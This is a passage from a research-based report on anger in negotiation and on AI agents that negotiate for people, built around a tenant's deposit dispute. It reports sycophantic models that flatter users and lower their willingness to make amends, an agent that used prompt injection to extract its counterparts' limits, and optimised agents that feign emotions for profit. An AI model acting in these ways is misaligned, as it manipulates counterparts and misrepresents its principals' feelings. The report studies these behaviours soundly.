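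Some of the long-term evidence favors anger. Van Kleef and De Dreu (2010), in *Longer-term consequences of anger expression in negotiation*, had 74 students do a version of the phone sale and then negotiate a second, unrelated sale. Students who believed they were meeting the same buyer again demanded 32.1 points out of 50 if the buyer had been angry the first time, and 38.3 if not. Those who had faced an angry buyer expected a tough opponent and lowered their demands in advance. The earlier anger made no difference when students believed the buyer was new.

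The students also formed a much worse impression of the angry buyer, but they had little opportunity to act on it because they couldn't choose another partner or secretly do harm. Their lower demands are therefore compatible with the sabotage in Wang's experiments. Anger can leave someone with a lasting reputation for toughness, which helps as long as the other side has to keep dealing with them openly. A landlord, unlike those students, can decline to renew a lease.

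An apology may limit the damage. In a second experiment, Van Kleef and De Dreu found that apologising for the anger improved people's impressions of the angry party and made them more willing to meet again. However, the apology made people more cooperative only if they tended to value fair outcomes for both sides, while those mainly concerned with their own outcome competed harder.

### Anger that looks fake

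Feigned anger may fail immediately if the other side sees through it. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef, 2013) compared surface acting, in which people put on an angry expression without feeling anything, with deep acting, in which they make themselves feel the anger first.

Anger can backfire when it is faked. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes an experiment in which students played the seller of a used car. They thought they were bargaining by video link, but they were watching a recording of an actor, who made the same offer in every version. He was neutral in one version, recalled something that had really made him angry in another, and only put on an angry expression in the third. Sellers demanded less when he felt the anger than when he was neutral, because he seemed tough. When he faked it, they trusted him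 less, demanded more, and had little wish to deal with him again.

A face-to-face experiment also found that surface-acted anger raised demands. Faking it was therefore worse than showing no emotion at all.

Whether people believe the anger seems to matter in text as well as on video. Jang and Bottom cite a 2014 study by Tng and Au in which anger won no concessions unless people thought it was sincere. Earlier experiments often used written anger, as Harvard Program on Negotiation points out, and writing has no stiff smile or wrong tone of voice to give away a fake. This may help an AI agent fake anger, since it usually writes, but a landlord who knows that software wrote the letter may still doubt that the anger is real.

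People also seem to judge invented anger more harshly than concealed anger. *So You Want Me to Believe You're Happy or Angry?* (Ye, Lelieveld and colleagues, 2023) compared opponents who felt angry but claimed to be happy with opponents who felt happy but claimed to be angry. Both were equally deceptive, but participants were more likely to give a bonus to those who had hidden their anger. If the same holds for agents, a landlord who learns that the tenant was angrier than her letter suggested will probably mind less than one who learns that the letter exaggerated her anger. A businesslike letter is also less deceptive than pretending to be happy, and may not be deceptive at all.

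### When the agent makes up the anger

If the tenant is furious and her agent relays her anger, the anger is not feigned, because she feels it even though she didn't type the words. But when a calm property manager orders a furious letter, or a mildly annoyed tenant's agent calls the landlord "a thief and a disgrace", nobody on the sender's side feels the anger expressed in the message.

An agent that overstates its principal's anger shares the features that seem to make faked anger backfire for human negotiators. Its message misrepresents how the principal feels, and later contact can expose this. For example, a landlord who receives an angry letter from a tenant's agent may phone the tenant about the keys and find her friendly. He may then doubt the rest of the letter, including its threat to file a claim.

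The landlord's reaction to the agent's feigned anger will be real. If he replies with an insult and the tenant reads it, she may become as angry as the agent had pretended she was. In Campagna's studies, feigned anger between two people could turn into genuine anger. An agent that feigns anger could likewise make two fairly calm people angry with each other.

The comparison does not hold for guilt. Most people dislike faking anger, which probably limits how often they do it. On average, the business students in Jang and Bottom's imaginary negotiations put the cost of sending an angry message at about 26,800 points, more than twice the cost of receiving one and well above the 15,000 at stake. In another of the studies, adults recalling a real negotiation reported very little faked anger, though somewhat more towards enemies than towards family.

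An agent can write the letter without that reluctance, and the principal may never have to read it. She might then order anger that she would have been ashamed to perform herself. She may also skip the generosity that guilt prompted in the 2019 studies, which would save her money but remove something that helped repair the relationship. These are guesses, because none of the experiments on feigned anger involved someone ordering it from an agent.

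### Is the higher settlement worth the risk?

Anger may raise the amount of a settlement but make settling less likely, so the tenant needs to compare the two effects. The following invented numbers show how.

Suppose she has lost the photographs she took when she moved in. Her chance of winning in court is now just under 47 percent, so after costs of 60 her fallback is worth 500 instead of 900. The landlord doesn't know about the photographs and would still pay up to 1,050 to avoid a hearing. A calm letter has an 80 percent chance of settling the matter at 800. If it fails, she goes to court. The calm letter is therefore worth

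0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 500 = 740.

An angry letter would bring a settlement of 950 with probability *q*. Its expected value is 950*q* + 500(1 − *q*), or 500 + 450*q*, which exceeds 740 only if *q* is greater than 240 / 450, or about 53 percent. Anger can therefore reduce her chance of a settlement from 80 percent to 54 percent and still leave her slightly better off on average.

In general, let *F* be the fallback, *C* the calm settlement, *p* its probability, and *A* the angry settlement. Provided that both settlements are better than the fallback, anger pays when

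*q* > *p*(*C* − *F*) / (*A* − *F*).

The formula compares how much each settlement would improve on the fallback, so anger is less risky for someone with a good fallback, who loses little if the talks fail. It is riskier when the expected gain from it is small. If anger wins nothing extra, as in Jang and Bottom's experiment, any drop in the chance of a settlement leaves the negotiator worse off on average.

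A continuing relationship adds a cost. Suppose the tenant needs a reference from this landlord, or rents a parking space from him. Let *D* be the average loss she expects from his resentment, whether or not they settle. The condition becomes

*q* > (*p*(*C* − *F*) + *D*) / (*A* − *F*).

If *D* is 100, the angry letter needs a 76 percent chance of settling to break even. At 210 it needs a 100 percent chance, and above that it can't break even. If she values telling the landlord what she thinks of him for its own sake, she can subtract that value from *D*.

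| Change to the example | Chance of settling that the angry letter must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Fallback is 700 instead of 500 | 32% |
| Angry settlement is 850 instead of 950 | 69% |
| After an angry settlement, the landlord pays a tenth less than he promised | 68% |
| Anger wins nothing extra | 80% |
| Resentment costs her 100 later | 76% |

The tenant's main problem is that she doesn't know *q*. The eBay disputes offer a very rough guide. On average, each additional percentage point of angry words went with 41 percent lower odds of settlement. At that rate, an 80 percent chance of settlement would fall to the break-even level of 53 percent after an increase of about 2.4 points, or roughly one more angry word in every 40. Her 17-word instruction to the agent contains both "thief" and "ruin". But the eBay figures are correlations from messages that mostly contained little or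 no anger, so she can't use them to forecast how this landlord would respond.

The calculation also assumes that she can send only one letter. If she sends the calm one first and the landlord refuses, she can no longer expect the 740, and her alternative to an angry letter is the 500 she expects from court. With *D* at 100, an angry second letter is then worth sending if it has even a 22 percent chance of settling at 950. She can't easily reverse the order, because a landlord she has already called a thief may not believe a polite letter afterward.

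## What do people tell their agents to do, and does talking to an AI make them angrier?

The tenant told an app to call her landlord a thief, which she might never do to his face. Studies of whether people behave worse through agents than directly seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, people made their agents fairer than they were themselves, while in another they authorised more deception, a category that included strategic displays of anger.

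### People who programmed fairer agents

In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (2018), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch had some people play bargaining games directly and others program an agent to play for them. The agents did exactly what their principals had specified.

In two of the experiments, players divided 20 lottery tickets in the take-it-or-leave-it ultimatum game and in a variant where the proposer keeps their share even if the offer is rejected. People offered more tickets when they set an agent's offer in advance than when they made the offer themselves. Those who programmed an agent to respond for them were also more likely to reject offers of only 2 or 3 tickets than those who responded themselves. Both results fit a norm of sharing evenly.

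Another experiment repeated van Kleef's phone sale with 96 sellers. The buyer was a program whose best offer was worth only 140 of a possible 760 points. Sellers who used an agent taught it by deciding how to answer three sample offers in each of seven rounds.

| | Through an agent | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Share who accepted an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 39% | 62% |
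| Points by which phone sellers lowered their demands | 80 | 266 |
| Share of phone sellers who reached a deal | 23% | 44% |

Sellers without a deal got no tickets for the prize draw. Because the agents held firm, 77 percent of their principals got nothing, compared with 56 percent of the people who bargained for themselves.

A "fair" agent in these experiments made more generous offers and was less forgiving of bad ones. The tenant thinks her landlord is cheating her, so the same concern for fairness could lead her to choose a tougher agent. De Melo and colleagues also mention an experiment by Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld that is closer to a dispute, because one player could betray the other's trust. People who programmed agents for that game took slightly more revenge than people who played it themselves, although the agents faced only other agents.

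Deciding in advance, rather than using a machine, may be what changed people's behavior. In a further experiment with 300 people, those who decided in advance which offers they would accept, but used no agent, accepted 46 percent of the unfair offers. People who programmed an agent accepted 45 percent, and people who responded on the spot accepted 60 percent. De Melo and colleagues conclude that planning for every case makes people think about what is fair in general. The tenant does something like this when she sets her thresholds of 1,150 and 900, but probably not when she types "Tell him he's a thief".

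Using an agent can also make the other side less generous. People offered an average of 7.3 tickets to another person but 6.3 to an agent representing one. De Melo and colleagues suggest that designers could narrow this gap by emphasising the human the agent represents.

### People who authorised more deception

In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) had people rate 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). In one of them, the agent "strategically expresses anger toward the opponent to extract concessions".

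In their largest study, 741 people imagined negotiating for something important, such as a house or a car, either by themselves or by programming an agent to do it. The researchers combined the ratings for lying, withholding information and showing negative emotion into one deception score. It averaged 4.17 for people with an agent and 3.86 for people without one, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

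Inexperienced negotiators accounted for most of that gap, since experienced ones approved of deception to a similar degree either way. A follow-up with 173 people found a gap of similar size, but the sample was too small for it to be statistically significant. Mell and colleagues report the gap only for the combined score, so people may not specifically want more anger from an agent.

People had reservations about anger, and were typically more willing to authorise a firm agent than an angry one. Across the three studies in the paper, their average rating for tough bargaining, such as a very high opening demand, was between 5.0 and 5.2. Their average rating for negative emotion, which covered anger, disgust, disappointment and dissatisfaction, was between 3.2 and 3.7, below the midpoint of the scale.

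A bad experience can change that. In the follow-up, people whose past negotiations had been more unpleasant were more willing to deceive, once the researchers controlled for how much negotiating they had done. In a direct test, 190 people chose tactics for their agents, bargained for ten minutes against what they thought was another participant's agent, and then chose again. The opponent was either tough, opening with a demand for nearly everything, or fair. It was also either nice or nasty, and the nasty versions often expressed anger.

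*Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives separate results for negative emotion. People's willingness to authorise negative emotion rose from 3.59 to 3.99 after a tough opponent and fell from 3.93 to 3.50 after a fair one. The opponent's manner had no reliable effect on the deception people authorised or on how many points either side earned.

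So an opponent who wouldn't give way made people more willing to use anger, even when that opponent was polite. A landlord who politely refuses the tenant's first two requests may have the same effect on her. People have often been refused a few times before they send an agent into a dispute.

### Rules, goals and deniability

These findings conflict less than they appear to. De Melo and colleagues measured how people divided money, and Mell and colleagues measured which tactics they would permit. Someone can want an equal split and still authorise a show of anger to get it. The stakes also differed, because de Melo's participants could win a prize while most of Mell's only imagined a negotiation.

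Mell and colleagues also suggest, as a further explanation, that the form of the instruction matters. De Melo's participants had to specify what the agent would do in each situation, which may have kept them thinking about fairness. A general permission to mislead or manipulate may be easier to excuse.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) provides some support for this. Participants reported the results of die rolls and could earn more by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 percent were when they delegated the reporting to a machine by giving it explicit rules. The share fell to about half when they chose examples for the machine to learn from, and to less than a fifth when they only set a goal for it. The researchers had predicted more cheating with examples and goals because both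 let people deny that they intended to cheat.

By analogy, how the tenant words her request may affect how much anger she is willing to cause. "Tell him he's a thief" works like a rule, because it specifies the insult and she can hardly deny having ordered it. "Get my money back, whatever it takes" only sets a goal. If the agent then threatens the landlord, she can tell herself she never asked for that. Most people instruct a language model in ordinary sentences, which make it easy to state a goal and leave out the method.

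The analogy is limited because a die roll has only one correct report, while an angry message can be honest. It fits the property manager, who orders an angry message without being angry, better than it fits a tenant who is really furious. The outcome also depends on what the agent does with a vague instruction.

### The discomfort of faking anger

Feigned anger can do lasting damage to a deal, and people also avoid it because they find it unpleasant. Jang and Bottom asked 100 adults how likely they were to express anger they didn't feel in a negotiation. 64 percent answered "never" about negotiations in general, and 63 percent did so even about negotiating with someone they disliked. They were less willing to fake anger than to bluff or bargain hard, and about as unwilling to fake it as to falsify information.

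In another of their studies, 300 people who negotiate at work considered a deal over a phone warranty worth up to $120. On average, they expected angry messages to win them about $30, but they wanted about $60 before they would feel all right about sending them. Sixteen percent said no amount would be enough. They expected polite messages to win them $52, on average, and wanted $41 to send them.

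The only clear predictor of whether people had concerns about faking anger was how uncomfortable they felt about it. How ethical they thought it was, how well they thought they could do it, and how much they expected to gain added little to the prediction. One participant, imagining a negotiation with a friend, expected the pretence to make them uneasy for the rest of it. Discomfort did not predict concerns when the other side was a stranger.

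An agent can remove much of this restraint. If it cut the required payment from $60 to below $30, the average person in the survey would expect to gain by sending the angry messages. But some of the $60 probably reflects worries about damaging the relationship, and an agent doesn't reduce that damage.

The size of this effect is a guess. The 100 adults in Jang and Bottom's study, who had no agent, rated how often they would fake anger at an average of 1.67 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). Mell's 190 participants, who were all programming an agent, gave negative emotion an average of 3.72. The difference is in the expected direction, but authorising a tactic isn't the same as using it often, and Mell's category also included milder emotions such as disappointment.

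### Flattery before the instruction

An AI can also affect how aggrieved its principal feels. The tenant will probably explain the dispute to the app before she tells it what to write, and the app's reply may make her feel more aggrieved. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. The work first appeared in 2025, and newer models may flatter less.

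The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to take responsibility or make amends. According to the 2025 preprint of the paper, willingness to make amends was 28 percent lower with a flattering model than with a non-flattering one when people considered a hypothetical conflict, and 10 percent lower when they discussed a conflict in a live chat.

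Part of the reason may be that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. A tenant who hears only that she is right to be upset isn't prompted to wonder whether the landlord sincerely believes she ruined the carpet.

These experiments measured how sure people were that they were right and how willing they were to make amends. Someone can be sure of being right without being angry, so the results do not establish that talking to an AI makes people angrier. The comparison group also talked to an AI that did not flatter them, and some of the difference could come from that model making people more conciliatory. Being less willing to make amends is also not always a mistake, since a tenant whose landlord has cheated her may owe him none. Flattery is most dangerous when both sides are partly at fault, as in the jersey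 dispute, where buyer and seller had each posted a bad review.

Still, the results suggest that an agent can amplify anger before it sends a message. Suppose a tenant opens the app mildly annoyed, and after ten minutes of sympathetic replies from the agent she dictates "he's a thief". Even if the agent only relays this, the landlord gets a message angrier than she was when she opened the app, and comparing the message with her instruction won't reveal the change.

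She is unlikely to notice this herself. Participants rated the flattering model's replies as better, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. Warning people doesn't seem to help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a real dispute with a model instructed to treat their actions as reasonable. Some saw a banner warning of flattery, and others saw one that also described its social harms. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

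A friend might have talked her down, but people who get used to a flattering AI may become a little less inclined to ask a friend. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI. The flattering AI's users had a smaller gap than the neutral group between how inclined they were to seek advice from close friends and family and how inclined they were to seek it from an AI. The difference was small (0.37 points on a seven-point scale) and seemed to come largely from feeling understood, not from feeling more certain.

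### Clients who expect too much

Some lawyers say AI is already making cases harder to settle. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (November 2026), attorneys complain that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, supplies wrong or irrelevant case law, and leads clients to second-guess their counsel.

Robert (2026) relays similar accounts from two law firms in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*. Patrick McEuen, director of operations at a firm in Ohio, said that some clients rely on AI advice to tell its lawyers what outcome to expect, even when the AI contradicts the lawyers' advice. Samanth Kompa, an employment lawyer in Ontario, described frank conversations with clients who had used AI and wanted to bring legally invalid claims against managers or co-workers.

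This is testimony from lawyers, whose advice competes with the AI's. They also don't hear from people who used AI to settle a dispute without hiring a lawyer. They complain about clients' expectations, not their anger, but expectations alone can prevent an agreement.

In the original deposit case, the tenant and the landlord both thought she had an 80 percent chance of winning the 1,200 in court. She would accept anything above 900 and he would pay up to 1,050. If a flattering AI persuades her that her chance is 95 percent, the claim is worth 0.95 × 1,200 − 60 = 1,080 to her, which is more than he will pay.

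More generally, let *t* be the tenant's estimate of her chance and *l* the landlord's. The range of settlements that suit both is

(1,200*l* + 90) − (1,200*t* − 60) = 150 − 1,200(*t* − *l*).

That range disappears once her estimate exceeds his by 12.5 percentage points. If both consult a flattering AI and each becomes just over six points too optimistic, there will be no deal they would both accept, however politely their agents write.

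## What do AI agents do when told to be angry or tough?

Telling an agent to sound angry can change its decisions as well as its wording, so it can lose a deal that both principals would have accepted. In the experiment by Luca and colleagues, buyer agents told to be angry reached a deal in about one negotiation in 250. Telling agents to bargain hard has had much smaller effects in other studies.

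### Angry buyers who wouldn't buy

Luca and colleagues had AI agents haggle in pairs over 350 real products, from $6 groceries to a $12.5 million property. Each agent was assigned one of five emotions or none, giving 36 buyer-seller combinations. Five language models each played both sides. With two budgets and three repetitions, the design called for 378,000 negotiations.

In each round, the seller named a price, and the buyer accepted it, made a counter-offer, or ended the talks. Talks that reached the round limit counted as failures.

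| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Buyer rejected | Ran out of rounds | Average discount when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 0% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 34.53% | 10.0% |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 55.73% | 31.18% | 8.0% |
| None | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 10.1% |

*How negotiations ended, averaged over five models, both budgets and all seller emotions.*

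In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was only 80 percent of the product's wholesale cost, while the seller was told not to go below wholesale, so the buyer should have refused. If every deal came from the other half, the deal rates there were about 0.8 percent for angry buyers, 31 percent for buyers with no emotion and 58 percent for happy ones. The true rates are slightly lower, because agents occasionally broke their limits. The impossible budget therefore halves the overall rates but can't explain the gap between the three groups.

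In the other half, the buyer could spend 20 percent more than the retail price, so it could easily afford the seller's opening price. Angry buyers rejected 87 percent of deals overall, so even if they rejected every impossible deal, they must have rejected at least 74 percent of the possible ones.

Some of those rejections may have been misclassified. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each of the buyer's replies as an acceptance, a rejection or more haggling. It might have mistaken a furious "absolutely not" for the end of the talks when the buyer was only refusing that price. Human annotators agreed with its labels 76 to 84 percent of the time for anger, depending on which model was bargaining, and about as often when the agents had no emotion (73 to 86 percent). Misclassification therefore probably doesn't explain why angry buyers did so much worse.

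### What the angry agents had been told

The angry agents' instructions included the line "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value", which is advice for a seller. Nobody asks a buyer for a discount, and a buyer who "reinforces value" is arguing for a higher price. The happiness instructions mention "strong margins", which also concern only the seller. Luca and colleagues print one set of instructions for both roles, so the buyers may have received instructions that made little sense for them.

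The odd wording did not cause the failures, though. The researchers also ran a version with the emotion label but without the advice. Averaged across seller emotions, angry buyers in that version closed 0.41 percent of negotiations, buyers with no emotion 15.2 percent, and happy buyers 28.9 percent. These rates were almost exactly the same as before. Differences of a couple of points mean little here, because when neither agent had an emotion, the two versions used the same prompts and still had deal rates of 16.4 and 18.7 percent.

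The label "anger" alone therefore stopped nearly all the buyers from buying. The models probably learned this behavior from human writing, in which angry customers often storm out.

Anger did less damage in sellers than in buyers. Angry sellers reached a deal in about 6 percent of negotiations, compared with 12 percent for sellers with no emotion. Luca and colleagues point out that part of the difference between the roles comes from the rules of the game, which let only the buyer end the talks. In the deposit dispute either side can stop negotiating, so an angry agent on either side could end the talks as the angry buyers did.

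Angry buyers closed only 0.02 percent of their negotiations with happy sellers, even fewer than with angry sellers. In the human quarrels over the jersey, by contrast, buyers tended to cool down when the seller stayed calm. The full prompt told the agents to show their emotion throughout the conversation, which a person rarely does after getting a good offer. A tenant who orders an angry opening letter may not want her agent to stay just as angry after the landlord has apologised and offered 1,100.

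Agents have become much better negotiators since the five models, all from 2025 or earlier, came out. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built on business-school cases, found that leading models bargained about as well as MBA students. But greater skill may not prevent this failure. When its buyers had no emotion, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in 22.8 percent of negotiations, more than any other model. With angry buyers, that rate fell to 0.22 percent, and talks lasted an average of only 3.3 turns.

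### Concessions without a deal

Sellers seemed to concede fastest to angry buyers. By Luca and colleagues' measure, sellers cut their prices each round by an average of 12.7 percent of the retail price for angry buyers, 6.3 percent for buyers with no emotion and 4.5 percent for happy ones.

Ranked by concessions, the emotions fall in the same order as in van Kleef's phone sale, which ended before it was clear which deals would close. Talks with Luca's angry buyers lasted six turns on average, and then most of the buyers left. Judged by the sellers' concessions alone, anger would have looked like the best emotion for a buyer.

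The sellers may not have been reacting to the anger. If they made their largest cuts early, their average cut per round would be larger in short talks than in long ones, and talks with angry buyers were the shortest. The researchers also averaged concessions in dollars before scaling them by price, so a few expensive properties could outweigh hundreds of household goods.

Multiplying the average discount by the chance of a deal, happy buyers saved about 2.9 percent of the retail price per negotiation started. Buyers with no emotion saved 1.3 percent, fearful buyers 0.6 percent and angry buyers almost nothing. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39 percent of negotiations, compared with 15.33 percent for unemotional buyers, so each of their deals would have had to be worth about 39 times as much to make up the difference.

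Happy buyers also got discounts at least as large as buyers with no emotion did. Unlike the human sellers in the phone sale, these AI sellers don't seem to have exploited the buyer's cheerfulness. Fearful buyers did get better prices when they bought, but they rarely bought.

### Hard bargaining in an office market

Telling agents to be tough had no such drastic effect in Project Deal, a market in which Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each of the 69 participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then traded without checking back with them. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

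Participants gave their agents quite different instructions. One wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify everyone who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with the other participants'.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for those asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Their chance of selling an item differed from other sellers' by 5.2 percentage points, which was not significant either. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference well within what chance would produce.

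These results rule out a collapse like the one Luca and colleagues found, but not a moderate effect. The statistics for buyers imply a margin of error of about $4, so aggressive orders could have saved buyers around $3 an item or cost them more than $4, when the average item sold for $20. Anthropic concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but a buyer using the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, saved only $2.45 compared with one using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment could have missed an effect of that size from aggressive orders.

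Anthropic assigned the models at random in two of its four parallel markets, but people chose their own instructions. Those who asked for a hard bargainer may have differed in other ways, such as having better things to sell. Anthropic also acknowledges that its result is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

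Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a larger follow-up, found a small advantage for toughness. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade it for a better one. Anthropic then re-ran every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

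*未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Financial Times report, adds that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better than others. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that every participant would get one. Part of the tough agents' advantage may therefore have come from their counterparts' willingness to give way, and it could shrink in a market where every agent was tough.

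Toughness also couldn't make up for poor information. After a five-minute chat, an agent put two books in the same order as its principal 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Fighting hard for the wrong book doesn't help the principal. An agent in the deposit case could make the same mistake by fighting for Friday when the tenant cares more about an apology.

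### Warm agents and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations, in which an agent with "ruthless tactics" did poorly. The 253 participants, from more than 50 countries, wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent faced every other one in a chair sale, a lease negotiation between landlord and tenant, and a job negotiation. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions.

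The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs. Warm agents reached more deals in all kinds of negotiation and left their counterparts more satisfied. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one issue for another, warm agents also earned more points overall.

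Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents claimed more. Dominant agents also reached an impasse more often. Warmth seems to have helped mainly by preventing failed talks, while dominance improved the terms of the deals that were reached. The tenant's calm and angry letters involve the same trade-off.

The people who wrote warm instructions may also have been better at writing instructions. The contest also rewarded agents for leaving their counterparts satisfied, which gave everyone a reason to be pleasant. The counterparts who rated their satisfaction were AI agents too, but in a separate part of the competition, people's and agents' ratings of the same negotiations were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.54. All the negotiations were one-off, so grudges and reputations couldn't affect later ones.

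Besides setting the agent's manner, the best instructions for the lease and job negotiations told it to work out its priorities, set its walk-away point, consider what the other side wanted, and keep this reasoning to itself. That agent earned the most points and had the second-highest satisfaction ratings in the competition.

Another agent used *prompt injection*, which exploits a weakness that people don't have. It slipped instructions into its messages that made other agents reveal what they would accept. It was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12 percent for counterpart satisfaction. A landlord using an AI agent might get the tenant's limit of 900 this way without either side becoming angry.

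### Do models express the right amount of anger?

An agent that relays the tenant's anger has to match its strength, and models may produce too much by default. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had four language models act out the jersey dispute 250 times each and compared them with 248 pairs of people. They gave the models personalities and priorities that matched the distribution among the human participants. They used an emotion classifier to score the anger in each message from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores over the course of the dispute.

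| Who argued | Average anger | Disputes in which someone walked away | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 13% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 22% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 18% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 53% | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0% | 7.3 |

*The models' anger scores are the human average plus the gap that Kwon and colleagues report for each model.*

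All four models expressed more anger than people did, and Claude expressed more than twice as much. Kwon and colleagues found this surprising because language models usually come across as agreeable. Each model's anger also varied less from one dispute to the next than people's did. Some people were furious over the jersey and others hardly minded. If agents show the same pattern, they may make a mildly annoyed tenant and a livid one sound much alike.

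The scores probably exaggerate the difference, because the classifier doesn't distinguish hostility from a calm account of a grievance. In a sample dispute from Kwon and colleagues, Claude plays a buyer who thanks the seller for offering to remove a review, explains why an apology is important, and gives up the refund. The classifier scored that message 0.87, though most readers would call it conciliatory. Models tend to state their feelings in full sentences, which may explain part of their higher anger scores.

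The experiment also didn't test how agents relay a principal's anger. The models were given a story about a wrong jersey and an insulting review, but no principal whose anger they had to match. A direct test would give an agent messages from real people whose level of anger was known, and ask both the senders and the recipients how angry the agent's version sounded. Without such a test, we don't know whether an agent instructed to "Tell him he's a thief" usually conveys more anger than the tenant intended or less.

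Claude expressed the most anger of any participant in the jersey disputes but never walked away, while Gemini expressed less anger and walked away from more than half. An AI agent can therefore express a lot of anger and still settle, so the link between anger and walking out in Luca's experiment must come at least partly from how the researchers set up the task.

### Choosing an emotion for profit

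An agent can change emotions during a negotiation and doesn't have to take them from its principal. *EvoEmo* (2025) is a system that searches for the sequence of emotions that earns a buyer agent the most. It tries many rules for moving from one emotion to another, then keeps the ones that do well and recombines them into new rules. In simulated sales, the resulting agents closed more deals and saved more money than agents with one fixed emotion or none.

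This fits the failure of Luca's angry buyers, who could not calm down when the price fell. An agent optimised in this way would also disregard its principal's feelings, showing anger whenever anger helped, even if the tenant felt none. Feigned anger of this kind caused lasting damage between human negotiators, which a simulated sale can't measure because it ends once the price is settled.

### Why the results differ

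Differences between models can't fully explain the different results. GPT-4o-mini ran every agent in Vaccaro's competition, where telling agents to be dominant had moderate drawbacks and some benefits. In Luca's experiment, angry buyers run by the same model closed 0.01 percent of their negotiations, the lowest rate of any model.

The wording of the order probably explains much of the gap. "Emotion: ANGER" gives the agent a character to play and lets it decide how that character would respond to an offer. "Negotiate hard and lowball at first" describes a way of reaching a deal, and "at first" implies that the agent should give way later. An order about style, such as the one for an exasperated cowboy, doesn't change the bargaining. A tough negotiator can also badly want a deal, but on good terms.

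In Luca's experiment, one rejection ended the negotiation for good, but in Anthropic's market, an agent whose lowball offer failed could raise it or try another seller. A blunder in one conversation was therefore much less likely to affect the market's final results. The participants who asked for aggressive agents there also knew they would meet their colleagues afterwards to exchange the goods, which may have kept their instructions mild.

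Luca's buyers also had nothing to be angry about. They were just shopping, sometimes for groceries. An agent that has to show anger without a grievance can direct it only at the price or the seller, and the obvious way to show it is to reject the price. The agents in the jersey dispute had a complaint and could trade refunds, reviews and apologies, so they could be angry about the review and still accept an offer on the refund.

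The tenant's case resembles the jersey dispute in this respect. She has a real complaint about her deposit, and her agent can express it without rejecting the landlord's offer. But if she types only "be furious with him", her order is much like the one Luca's buyers had, and the agent may not use the complaint at all.

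## What happens when an AI softens the message?

People tend to think better of someone who makes a message friendlier on an AI's advice. It is much less clear whether they also concede more or settle more often. The closest evidence from live disputes comes from AI mediators, which try to calm both sides instead of rewording one side's messages.

### An AI mediator in the jersey dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play the seller in the jersey dispute. GPT-4o always played the buyer, though the sellers learned this only afterwards. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator recruited online, and the rest had no mediator.

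Human and AI mediators got nearly the same instructions. They were to let the two sides resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in if the sides became hostile, got stuck, misunderstood each other or made impossible demands. After each message, a small model rated the need to intervene from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, a larger model, GPT-5, wrote a message to the disputants.

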